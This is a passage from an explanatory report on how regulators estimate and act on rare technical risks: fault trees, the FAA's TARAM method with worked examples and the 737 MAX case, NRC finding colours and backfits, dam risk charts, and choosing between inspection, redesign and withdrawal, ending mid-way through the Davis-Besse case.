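An analyst can use a fault tree to estimate the rate of an accident that has never even nearly happened, because the method needs data only on the individual parts. But most of the very small rates it produces depend on the assumption that the parts fail independently.

The two independent pumps in the first section would fail together once in a million attempts. If 5 percent of each pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both will fail about once in 20,000 attempts, 50 times as often. Nuclear analysts estimate this shared fraction from records of past common-cause failures. According to the National Academies, the FAA's in-service method does not include such a calculation. FAA staff use judgement to account for common causes, and mostly do the same to fill in missing probabilities in a chain of events.

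Independence is especially doubtful for software. Some designers have several teams write the same program separately, then combine the versions' outputs by majority vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they aren't, it could be as high as 1 in 100. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini point out that versions can fail together even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are hard for everybody.

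Testers also can't easily prove that versions fail independently. If the versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, and the calculation that assumes independence could still be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

### Asking experts

Most of these methods rely on someone's opinion where data are missing. The FAA asks its engineers to write down the basis for each such estimate. When the uncertainty or the stakes are high, it recommends repeating the calculation with a high and a low value, varying only one or two inputs at a time to avoid an unrealistic worst case.

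In structured expert judgement, analysts question several experts separately and ask for ranges instead of single numbers. In the method that the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991, the experts also answer questions from their field to which the analyst knows the answers. Experts whose ranges are narrow and usually contain the true answer get more weight in the final estimate. These test questions help expose experts who are confidently wrong, but analysts have to assume that experts who do well on them will also do well on a failure nobody has seen, and there may be no way to check that.

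Experts often base their confidence in a new product on the past success of its design method. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much confidence that record justifies. An observer who starts with no opinion and has seen n successes in n projects should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target.

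### How past estimates turned out

The best-known failure of such estimates concerns the Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* accident, reported that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in every 68 flights.

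The managers' figure would have meant one loss in about 270 years of daily launches. The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* were too few to support a risk that low, since the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 8. In 2011, with almost the whole flight record available, NASA analysts estimated that the risk had been about 1 in 10 on the early flights and about 1 in 90 by the end. If they were right, NASA had about an 8 percent chance of completing those first 24 flights safely. The 2011 estimate fits the record much better than the managers' figure does, but the analysts already knew what had gone wrong when they made it.

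The reactor record is harder to interpret. In 1975 the NRC's Reactor Safety Study estimated that an American reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about one core melt. Three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have destroyed five reactor cores.

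This does not clearly show that the estimate was wrong, because with an expected value of one, three or more accidents would still happen by chance about 8 percent of the time. The study also covered American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. The five meltdowns are stronger evidence against treating reactors as independent, because a single tsunami led to three of them. Even 20,000 reactor-years without an accident would not have confirmed the estimate, since by the rule of three they would only support an upper limit of about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years.

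### Downer's explanation for reliable airliners

Airliners seem to contradict this. Nobody can test a system for a billion hours, yet John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, estimates that accidents due to technical failure are so rare that critical systems must run for more than a billion hours between them. Downer tries to explain how this can be in *Rational accidents* (2023).

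Downer summarises the argument in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, an article for the book's publisher. He argues that tests and models always simplify the world. To build something that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to understand everything likely to happen to it in that time. To make it ten times as reliable, they have to anticipate conditions that are ten times as rare. Long before a billion hours, something will happen that nobody thought to test, so no assessment can establish that a new design will fail only once in a billion hours.

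Downer thinks the industry made airliners so reliable by learning from service experience. Manufacturers investigated accidents and close calls for decades and corrected what they found. They also kept the basic design of the airliner stable, so that the lessons from one model still applied to the next, even when this meant delaying or giving up new materials and layouts that promised a commercial advantage. Regulators could not fully enforce this stability, because somebody always has to judge whether a change is minor.

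If Downer is right, a new kind of system cannot become as reliable as an airliner by copying the aviation industry's calculations. Downer applies this to nuclear power, and argues that the way engineers manage reliability in aviation is highly specific to that field. The Shuttle's history fits his account, since much of its improvement followed accident investigations. But aviation had both careful assessment and long experience at the same time, and we cannot tell from its safety record alone how much each contributed.

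The best defence of the calculations that I would put against this comes from Littlewood and Strigini in 2011, twelve years before the book.

Some defenders of probabilistic assessment agree that nobody can establish extremely low failure rates before a system enters service. But they think the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone calculates it, and that probability is the natural way to argue about it. Even the claim that stable designs are safer than new ones is a claim about how often each will fail. If a calculation shows that the grounds for trusting a system are weak, they count that as a benefit of the method.

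They would also have analysts state both the failure rate and their confidence in it. A claim of one in a billion with 60 percent confidence is very different from the same claim with 99 percent. They object to a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because a protection system with a few lines of code allows much stronger evidence than a national air traffic control network. They worry that if regulators give up on numbers, they will fall back on checking whether developers followed recommended practices, although there is little hard evidence of how well those practices work.

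Littlewood and Strigini see few honest choices when nobody can demonstrate that a system is as reliable as required. Its owners can keep it out of service, or use it while openly admitting that they have limited confidence it meets the requirement. The authorities can also set a less strict requirement, at least for the system's first years, and publicly defend it as a decision about acceptable risk.

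## Deciding whether a risk requires mandatory action

A regulator needs more than an estimated failure rate to decide whether to act. A fault that brings down one aircraft in 190 million flight hours may be tolerable in a dozen old freighters but not in a thousand new airliners. The FAA takes a fault from first report to decision through a procedure called Monitor Safety/Analyze Data. Within it, engineers use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to calculate the risk from faults in airliners. According to the FAA's draft policy statement *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, engineers had a formal method only for engines before the first TARAM handbook came out in 2011, and otherwise relied mainly on engineering judgement.

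### From the first report to the review board

Manufacturers have to tell the FAA about certain failures and defects, and airlines and repair stations file their own reports. Pilots and mechanics can also report problems voluntarily. A senior engineer, or preferably a group that includes one, sorts the reports by asking questions such as these:

- Is there a danger that needs correcting immediately?
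- Does an existing airworthiness directive already deal with it?
- Could the same design fault affect other products?
- Is the risk negligible?

Reports of negligible risk stay on file so that staff can notice if the same small fault recurs. In an urgent case, the engineer calls an emergency meeting of the Corrective Action Review Board, and the FAA can issue an emergency directive before the engineer has finished the full risk analysis. The engineer must still complete the analysis afterwards.

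For everything in between, the engineer calculates the risk first. The FAA requires a case to go to the board if the calculated risk is above two-thirds of the risk guideline, or if the engineer recommends mandatory action at any level of risk. The two-thirds threshold makes it less likely that a slightly optimistic estimate will keep a dangerous fault off the board's agenda.

The manager of the responsible FAA branch and a technical adviser co-chair the board. The engineer presenting the case attends, along with at least three other engineers, one of whom must have experience with the kind of hazard under review. Specialists in flight testing, production, and aircraft operation and maintenance also take part. Before the meeting, someone who did not do the analysis must review its assumptions and results. The FAA recommends, but does not require, that those who calculate and present the risk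 take no part in the decision.

The board tries to reach consensus, and the branch manager decides if it can't. If the risk is above the guideline and the board chooses to do nothing, the manager must sign a memo accepting the risk. The memo records who took responsibility, which would matter a great deal after an accident.

Some directives do not need a risk calculation because the FAA has already decided, in its rules on fuel-tank explosions and widespread fatigue damage, that certain conditions require mandatory action. An engineer still has to bring these cases to the board, but a low calculated risk is not a reason to drop them.

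### What goes into the calculation

TARAM extends the arithmetic of rate times exposure to include what happens after the fault occurs:

fleet risk = frequency × exposure × conditional probability × fatal injury ratio × people exposed

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Frequency | How often the fault occurs, per flight hour or per flight |
| Exposure | Number of aircraft × hours flown per day × days remaining |
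| Conditional probability | The chance that the fault, once it occurs, leads to a particular unsafe outcome, such as an uncontrolled crash |
| Fatal injury ratio | The average share of people aboard who die in that kind of outcome |
| People exposed | The average number of seats, including the crew's |
| Chance of going undetected | For wear-out failures, the chance that nobody finds the damage before it causes the outcome or an obvious major failure |

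For wear-out failures, the engineer uses a Weibull forecast of how many aircraft will develop the damage and multiplies it by the chance that the damage goes undetected. This product replaces frequency and exposure.

The FAA calculates fatal injury ratios from past accidents, including those in which nobody died, and counts deaths on the ground. An engineer using these ratios must be careful about where to end the chain of events. If the outcome is a collapsed landing gear, the historical ratio already covers the fires and runway overruns that sometimes follow, so multiplying by a separate probability of fire would account for fire twice.

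A fault that stays hidden needs an adjustment, because it can contribute to an accident on later flights as well. The FAA's formula is approximately:

effective frequency = frequency × (1 + half the longest hidden period ÷ length of one flight)

If mechanics check a part every 100 flights, a failure goes unnoticed for another 50 flights on average, so the engineer multiplies the frequency by 51.

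Design errors in software are also hard to assess because they are present on every flight and so have no failure rate of their own. The engineer has to use the frequency of the next important event in the chain, such as the failure of a sensor the software depends on, and then estimate what the crew will do.

The FAA uses two other measures as well as expected deaths. Weighted events leave out the number of people exposed, so one crash that kills everyone aboard counts as 1, and a crash that kills half of them counts as 0.5. Individual risk also leaves out the exposure of the fleet, and gives the chance of death per flight hour for one person aboard:

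individual risk = frequency × conditional probability × fatal injury ratio

### The FAA's risk guidelines

The draft handbook gives these figures for deciding whether a fault is a safety issue and how urgent it is:

| Measure | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Fleet risk over the fleet's remaining life, 150 or more people aboard | 3 deaths |
| The same, fewer than 150 people aboard | 0.02 weighted events |
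| Individual risk, if nobody orders a correction | 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Individual risk at which to consider urgent action | 1 in 1 million per flight hour |
| Individual risk at which airliners should not carry passengers for any period | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |

A case goes further if the risk exceeds either the fleet guideline or the first individual guideline. The two fleet guidelines are equally strict for an aircraft with 150 people aboard, since 3 ÷ 150 = 0.02. For smaller aircraft, using weighted events protects the people aboard. A freighter carrying four people would reach three expected deaths only at 0.75 expected total losses, so a regulator who counted only deaths could leave a very dangerous fault uncorrected.

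Risk also accumulates while manufacturers prepare a correction and airlines carry it out. The FAA applies the same limits of 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events to this period. If the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger airline, the limits fall to 1 death or 0.0067 weighted events. Even when the risk is within these limits, the FAA wants the correction made as soon as reasonably practical.

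The FAA describes its figures as "not risk thresholds that limit or compel safety action". The board can order action when the risk is below these figures, or decline to order it when the risk is above them, but the FAA expects risk to be the main consideration and such exceptions to be rare.

A good reason not to treat the figures as automatic triggers is that they would require action on a failure rate the FAA accepts when it approves a design. Suppose a catastrophic failure exactly meets the design target of one in a billion flight hours. In the imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft, it would cause an expected 0.09 crashes. If everyone aboard died in each crash, that would be more than four times the guideline of 0.02. The FAA tells engineers not to use TARAM to confirm or overturn past design approvals.

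The FAA released the draft handbook for public comment in March 2025. In *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment*, Dickstein (2025) expected it to influence the FAA's approach to risk in other work, such as approving replacement parts. The FAA does not appear to have published a final version, although its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts awaiting comment in late September 2026. The FAA's order on Monitor Safety/Analyze Data still cites the 2011 policy, which the new handbook would replace.

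### The short-circuiting capacitors

In the FAA's example from the previous section, an airliner's capacitors had short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours. Each short circuit had a 0.005 probability of bringing down the aircraft. The FAA's fatal injury ratio for an uncontrolled crash is 0.68, and the aircraft has room for 78 people.

The manufacturer expects an average of 335 aircraft to fly 2.1 hours a day for another 33 years, or 12,053 days.

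- Future exposure: 335 × 2.1 × 12,053 = 8.48 million hours
- Expected short circuits: 8.48 million × 9 ÷ 8.64 million = 8.8
- Expected crashes: 8.8 × 0.005 = 0.044
- Weighted events: 0.044 × 0.68 = 0.030
- Expected deaths: 0.030 × 78 = 2.3

Because the aircraft carries fewer than 150 people, the engineer compares 0.030 weighted events with the guideline of 0.02. The fault exceeds the guideline, so in the FAA's example it warrants an airworthiness directive, issued after the usual public comment period. If the FAA used its limit of three deaths for aircraft of every size, the same fault would fall within the limit.

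The individual risk is much further from its limit:

9 ÷ 8.64 million × 0.005 × 0.68 = 3.5 in a billion per flight hour

The risk from the capacitor is about one twenty-eighth of the guideline of 1 in 10 million. The capacitor poses very little danger to a passenger on any particular flight, but over the 8.48 million hours of flying that the regulator is responsible for, there is about a 4 percent chance that it will bring down an aircraft.

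If a failure occurs at a constant rate, the fleet's weighted events equal the individual risk multiplied by the hours the fleet has left to fly. The two guidelines are equally strict when a fleet has 200,000 hours left, because 0.0000001 × 200,000 = 0.02. Two airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 180,000 hours, so the fleet guideline is stricter for any fleet of ordinary size.

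The individual guideline is useful for very small fleets and for those close to retirement, whose owners might otherwise argue that too few flights remain for the danger to matter. It also protects people on unusually dangerous flights. For example, airlines may sometimes fly with certain equipment out of order, which can make a fault much more dangerous. The FAA lets engineers calculate individual risk separately for such flights if they can show statistically that at least ten will take place. It doesn't want them to assume the worst imaginable combination of conditions.

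### How much the example depends on its weakest number

These results assume that one burn-through in 20 starts an uncontrolled fire. With the worksheet's figure of 1 in 4, the fleet risk would be 0.15 weighted events, or about 12 deaths, and the individual risk would still be below its guideline. If the chance were less than 1 in 30, the fleet risk would also fall below its guideline. The fleet has had only one burn-through, which is too few to tell whether the chance is closer to 1 in 20 or 1 in 30.

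The draft contains other mistakes that could mislead somebody who copies the method. The worksheet gives 400 days as the time before the fleet's accumulated risk reaches the limit of 0.02. With the 562 aircraft now flying, the correct calculation is:

- Risk per day: 562 × 2.1 × 9 ÷ 8.64 million × 0.005 × 0.68 = 0.0000042 weighted events
- Time to reach 0.02: about 4,785 days, or 13 years

The proposed correction would take an average of two years to reach each aircraft, during which the fleet would accumulate about 0.003 weighted events. This is 15 percent of the guideline, although a note on the worksheet describes it as very close.

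The FAA's other example, a fleet of 53 freighters with cracking wing spars, contains an error that could change the decision. The expected loss was 0.16 aircraft, eight times the fleet guideline. The proposed corrective action would leave a risk of 0.035 weighted events while airlines carried it out. The FAA accepts this risk because it is below a limit of 0.04, but the limit in the draft's table is 0.02, which would make the action too slow.

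The freighters' individual risk of about 2 in a million per flight hour also looks wrong. The FAA tells engineers to convert the result from risk per flight to risk per flight hour, but the worksheet appears to skip this step. At an average of 2.7 hours per flight, the risk would be about 8 in 10 million. That is still well above the guideline of 1 in 10 million, but below the level at which the FAA would consider urgent action for a passenger aircraft.

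### The 737 MAX analysis of December 2018

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on that flight the sensor gave false readings. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive with instructions for crews on how to respond to such a failure.

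In December, FAA staff used TARAM to estimate that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life if nobody corrected the software, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020. Fifteen crashes as deadly as Lion Air's would kill about 2,800 people, more than 900 times the fleet guideline of three deaths.

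The method therefore correctly indicated that the fault needed correcting. The harder decision was whether the aircraft could keep flying until Boeing corrected the software, and the FAA allowed it. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

A short delay can be too risky even when a forecast for the whole life of a fleet makes it look safe. Most of the 737 MAX aircraft that the FAA expected to fly did not yet exist, so only a small part of the forecast risk fell in the months that Boeing needed for the software. But even a small chance of losing a full airliner is a large risk by the FAA's standards. A 1 percent chance of another crash like Lion Air's amounts to 1.9 expected deaths, which exceeds the draft handbook's limit of one death for preventing a second accident.

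According to the House committee, the forecast also assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the emergency directive and react correctly within ten seconds, with many alarms going off in the cockpit. Because TARAM multiplies its factors together, the forecast rises in direct proportion to the share of crews that fail. If one crew in ten failed instead of one in 100, the forecast would rise from 15 crashes to 150.

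Very little evidence supported the assumption that 99 percent of crews would recover. By December 2018, a faulty sensor had triggered the software on two Lion Air flights. One crew had recovered, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and the other had not. Two flights are too few to establish a rate, and neither crew had seen the directive, but they did not support the idea that only one crew in 100 would fail. The Ethiopian Airlines crew flew four months after the directive came out and still lost control.

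The public learned of the analysis at a House hearing in December 2019. A 2020 law requires the FAA to notify the responsible committees of Congress about a TARAM analysis after certain fatal accidents. The FAA applies the requirement to airliners with at least 30 passenger seats, and to freighters derived from them, when it will probably have to issue a directive to correct the design.

### The National Academies' criticisms and the FAA's reply

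The same law led to the National Academies' 2022 review of TARAM. The committee accepted the general approach of multiplying probability by severity. Most of its criticisms concerned the numbers engineers put into the formula. The engineers had no systematic way to estimate how pilots and mechanics would behave, and they relied heavily on individual judgement where data were missing. They also presented results without properly accounting for uncertainty. The committee wanted better data and more independent checking.

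In the capacitor example, the chance of a burn-through plausibly ranges from 0.3 to 48 percent, which is enough by itself to put the fleet risk anywhere from 0.0008 to 0.13 weighted events. The lower figure is far below the guideline of 0.02, and the upper one is more than six times the guideline. A board that sees only "0.03" can't tell that the risk could be on either side of the guideline by such a wide margin.

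The FAA revised its order in October 2023 and has since changed it again, citing both the 2020 law and the National Academies. As part of its response, the FAA advises repeating uncertain calculations with high and low values, especially for severe hazards and for results above two-thirds of the guideline. Under the draft handbook, analysts should also state how confident they are in their inputs and results. The FAA also updated the review board's membership.

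Engineers who investigate a fault in service must also share what they learn about pilots' responses with the staff who approve designs. This requirement is directly relevant to what went wrong with the 737 MAX. If designers assumed that crews would react within a few seconds, and airline reports show that they often take longer, the FAA can correct the assumption for the next aircraft as well.

These changes answer only part of the criticism. The draft handbook recommends testing probabilities that depend on human reliability, but it doesn't give engineers a method for estimating them. Varying one or two inputs at a time also can't show the combined effect of five or six uncertain ones. Analysts can estimate that effect by running the calculation thousands of times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. They could then tell the board how likely the risk is to exceed the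 guideline.

### Coloured findings at nuclear plants

The NRC usually judges a fault at one reactor by how much it raises the chance of damage to the core, rather than by expected deaths across a fleet. Its staff give each inspection finding a colour. When they can calculate the risk, they use these bands:

| Colour | Increase in core-damage frequency, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1 million |
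| White | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The color of the finding depends on how long the fault lasted. Suppose a broken emergency pump raises the chance of core damage by 1 in 50,000 per year, and nobody notices for three months. The increase averaged over the year is a quarter of that, or 1 in 200,000, so the finding is white. If the pump had been broken for the whole year, the finding would be yellow.

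The operator normally corrects a green finding under its own programme. Findings of other colours bring extra inspections, and several serious ones at the same plant can lead the NRC to order a shutdown. The colours tie the regulator's response more closely to the size of the risk than the FAA's guidelines do. Unlike those guidelines, they measure the risk of core damage, which can occur without killing anyone if the containment holds. For faults that could cause a large early release of radioactive material, the NRC uses limits ten times as strict.

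The NRC has similar limits for changes that operators propose. It normally rejects a change that would raise core-damage frequency by more than 1 in 100,000 per year. It can consider an increase between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total stays below about 1 in 10,000. Smaller increases are generally acceptable, but the operator must also show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and more than one layer of protection.

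In May 2025 an executive order required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. It also required the NRC to revise the process that assigns these colours, to reduce unnecessary burdens and focus on credible risks. The limits given here predate that revision, so anyone applying them should check the NRC's current guidance.

### Charts of deaths against probability for dams

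A dam failure can kill nobody or several thousand people, depending on how many people live downstream. Dam engineers therefore plot the annual chance of failure against the number of people who would probably die. The Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many large dams in the western United States, draws two guidelines on its chart, one at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per year and the other at an expected loss of 0.001 lives per year. The second line slopes because a dam that threatens more people has to be less likely to fail.

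Two imaginary dams show why it needs both:

| | Dam above a town | Dam above a campsite |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Deaths if it fails | 500 | 2 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.005 | 0.0004 |
| Guideline exceeded | Expected deaths | Chance of failure |

The first dam is very unlikely to fail but threatens so many people that its expected loss of life is five times the guideline. The second threatens few people, but they face an unusually high risk, like passengers in a small fleet of dangerous aircraft. As at the FAA, the guidelines don't compel action, but the bureau considers the case for repairs stronger the further a dam's risk exceeds either one.

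The chart also separates the chance of failure from the number of deaths, which TARAM combines. An expected three deaths could mean that three people will almost certainly die or that there is a 1 percent chance of losing 300, and the FAA's fleet guideline treats these alike. On a dam chart they are far apart, so officials can decide whether the larger disaster deserves more caution. The US Army Corps of Engineers separately considers dams whose failure could kill more than 1,000 people, even if the chance of failure is less than one in a million per year.

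## Choosing between repeated inspection, redesign and withdrawal from service

Once a regulator has decided that a fault needs mandatory action, it can order owners to inspect the part at set intervals while they keep using it, replace it with a better design, or stop using the system. Inspection is usually cheapest at first, but it leaves the fault in place. Redesign can remove the fault, though it may take years to reach every unit. Withdrawal ends the risk at once, but regulators rarely order it. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, states that the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history. That plant was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

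### A decision sequence

Seven questions, asked in this order, settle most cases:

1. Is the risk tolerable while owners prepare a remedy? If it is above the regulator's short-term limits, the units should stop operating until somebody has at least inspected them.
2. Does anyone know the cause? If not, engineers can't tell whether a new design would cure the fault, or whether inspectors are looking in the right place. Inspection is then a stopgap, and should cover more than the spot that failed.
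3. Does the damage show before it becomes dangerous? A fatigue crack usually does. A design error or a constant-rate failure usually doesn't, so inspection is little use against it.
4. Is the detection window long enough? If a crack grows from visible to fatal in 300 flights, an airline would have to look for it every few weeks.
5. Can inspectors reach the part with a method that finds this kind of damage? If not, owners may have to cut an access hole before inspection is worth ordering.
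6. How often will inspectors miss the damage?
7. What will each remaining remedy cost over the life of the fleet, and what new risks will it bring?

In a trial that the Federal Highway Administration published in 2001, fewer than one in ten state bridge inspectors found the weld cracks in the steelwork they had been asked to examine closely.

Suppose engineers expect 20 cracks in a fleet, each of which would destroy an aircraft and kill everyone aboard. If an inspection finds nine cracks in ten, the number missed depends on how many inspections fit into the detection window:

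- One inspection: 20 × 0.1 = 2 aircraft lost
- Two inspections: 20 × 0.01 = 0.2
- Three inspections: 20 × 0.001 = 0.02

Only the third result meets the FAA's fleet guideline of 0.02 weighted events, and even that result assumes each inspection has an independent chance of finding the crack. If an awkward angle hid the crack during the first inspection, it will probably do so again. When meeting the guideline depends on three or four near-perfect inspections in a row, redesign is the safer choice.

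Remedies can also do damage. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine while taking off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. Eight weeks earlier, mechanics had removed the engine and the pylon that held it to the wing for a bearing replacement that the manufacturer had recommended. They handled the two as one unit with a forklift and cracked the pylon. A new design has a different weakness because nobody has any service experience with it.

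### Interim inspections and terminating action

Regulators often order inspections first and a redesign later. These inspections are an interim action that keeps the risk down while the manufacturer finds the cause and makes the new parts. A modification that ends the duty to inspect is called a terminating action.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas Model DC–10–10 Airplanes* (1995) lets the airline choose between the two. Fatigue cracks had appeared along the top of the front spar, one of the main beams in the wing. The directive requires a first inspection by 10,000 landings or within 1,800 landings after the directive takes effect, whichever is later. Mechanics use an eddy current probe, which detects cracks by how they disturb an electric current in the metal. The next step depends on the inspection result.

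| Result | Action | Later inspections |
|---|---|---|
| No crack | None required; the airline may fit a preventive modification | At most 10,000 landings apart, or none after the modification |
| Crack covered by the standard repair | Repair before the next flight | Within 12,500 landings, then at most 7,000 apart |
| Crack needing a special repair | Repair before the next flight, by a method the FAA approves | Not specified |

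The modification ends the inspections only if the wing has no cracks. A cracked wing that has had the standard repair must still be inspected for as long as it flies, probably because a repair to cracked metal is less certain to last than a modification to sound metal.

The FAA estimated that each inspection would take 14 hours of work and cost $840 per aircraft. An airline that planned another 30,000 landings could expect about three more inspections, costing $2,520 in total. On labour alone, a modification that took more than 42 hours would cost more than the inspections it replaced. But an airline that puts off the modification risks finding a crack, which grounds the aircraft until mechanics repair it and commits the owner to inspections from then on.

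### Fan blades, a rudder valve and a bridge

On 17 April 2018 a fan blade broke in an engine of Southwest Airlines Flight 1380, a Boeing 737. Part of the engine's cover hit the fuselage and broke a window, and one passenger died. The NTSB found a fatigue crack at the root of the blade, where it slots into the hub. A blade on another Southwest 737 had broken in the same way in August 2016. The FAA proposed inspections a year later, but had not made them compulsory by the time of the 2018 accident.

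Three days after the 2018 accident, the FAA gave airlines 20 days to inspect every blade of this type that had made more than 30,000 flights. Later directives extended the inspections to blades with fewer flights and required repeat inspections, at first every 3,000 flights and then every 1,600.

Repeated inspection suited this fault because the cracks grew over thousands of flights, mechanics could reach the blades with an ultrasonic probe, and they could replace a cracked blade without changing the engine. The inspection method mattered as much as the interval. Mechanics had checked the broken blade with fluorescent dye at its last overhaul, but the NTSB concluded that the dye most likely could not have revealed the crack at that stage. The NTSB also recommended redesigning the engine cover so that a broken blade would be less likely to send pieces into the cabin.

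An older fault in the 737 needed a redesign. In September 1994, USAir Flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people aboard. The NTSB concluded in 1999 that a valve had jammed and that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command. It gave the same explanation for a 1991 crash in Colorado that killed 25. Tests showed that the valve could jam without leaving a mark, so a mechanic could take apart a dangerous valve and find nothing wrong.

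The FAA ordered repeated tests, new instructions for crews and then a redesigned valve. The NTSB argued that a better valve was not enough, because the rudder would still have no reliable backup. In 2002 the FAA ordered a new rudder control system and gave airlines six years to install it. The order came 11 years after the first crash, largely because investigators took so long to establish the cause.

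The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people. Because of a design error made in the 1960s, the steel plates that joined its beams at several critical points were half an inch thick, about half of what the loads required. State inspectors had examined the bridge every year since 1993, but their job was to find rust, cracks and other deterioration, and a plate in perfect condition can still be too thin. Only a new calculation of the plates' strength would have revealed the error, and standard calculations of a bridge's load capacity did not include such plates. Photographs taken years before the collapse show that some of the plates had bent. The NTSB said afterwards that such bending should prompt an engineering analysis.

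Minnesota officials had been choosing between inspection and redesign shortly before the collapse. Their consultants were worried about fatigue cracks in the beams and had offered two main options, reinforcing the beams or inspecting them closely and removing any defects. The state started with inspections, but neither option would have strengthened the plates.

### How much a remedy may cost

A backfit is a change that the NRC requires to an approved plant's equipment, procedures or organisation. *Backfitting*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the NRC to order any backfit necessary for adequate protection of public health and safety, regardless of cost. The NRC can order any other safety improvement only if the gain in protection is substantial and justifies the cost. The NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines* adds a third type, which brings a plant into compliance with existing rules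 and is also ordered without considering cost.

The NRC added cost to the rule in 1985. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, challenged the change in court. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, the court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what level of protection is adequate. The plant's owner normally chooses among the remedies that would reach that level, but if the NRC has to prescribe one, it may still consider cost.

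For improvements beyond adequate protection, the NRC also considers lost operating time, workers' exposure to radiation and any danger from making the plant more complicated. These factors are sensible, but the rule's weak point is that the NRC itself defines "adequate". An official who thinks a remedy is too expensive can avoid ordering it by deciding that the plant is already adequately protected.

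The NRC may soon face tighter limits on requiring changes to newer designs. The 2025 executive order on the NRC called for stringent thresholds that the agency must meet before requiring design changes once construction has begun. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would set thresholds for plants that use a pre-approved design or a factory manufacturing licence. As of September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

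The FAA does not always carry out a full cost-benefit analysis for an airworthiness directive. In a directive on corrosion in another aircraft, published on the same day as the DC-10 one, FAA officials reasoned that the original design rules already set a level of safety worth its cost, and that a directive only restores that level. Skipping the analysis saves time, but restoring that level of safety in hundreds of finished aircraft may cost many times as much as including it in the original design.

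British law puts more of the burden on owners. They must keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. An owner may refuse a safety measure only by showing that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

At the petrol depot from the second section, for example, spring-closed valves would cut expected overflows from 0.028 to 0.008 a year. Assume that one overflow in 50 explodes and kills ten people, that the depot will run for 25 years, and that preventing a death is worth £2 million.

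- Overflows avoided: 0.02 a year
- Deaths avoided: 0.02 ÷ 50 × 10 × 25 = 0.1
- Value of the deaths avoided: £200,000

If the valves cost £50,000, the owner should fit them under either country's approach. If they cost £600,000, three times the benefit, they would fail a plain comparison of cost and benefit. In Britain the owner would still have to argue that this cost is grossly disproportionate, and might lose. The law sets no fixed multiple, but analysts have used factors of up to about ten for the most serious risks, which here would require the owner to spend as much as £2 million.

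### Davis-Besse

The reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, had a steel lid six inches thick. Vertical tubes called nozzles, made of a nickel alloy known to crack, passed through the lid. The water inside the reactor contained boric acid, which can eat through ordinary steel if it leaks and stays wet.

In the spring of 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack can make a nozzle snap off and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. It told the NRC that stopping early could be costly and cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News'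 *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*.

NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of December. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In late November the company offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted and dropped the order. An NRC official later described the measures to GAO as "window dressing", because a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. The NRC also learned later that the operator assigned to start emergency cooling would have other duties.

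The NRC's risk estimate did not support the delay either:

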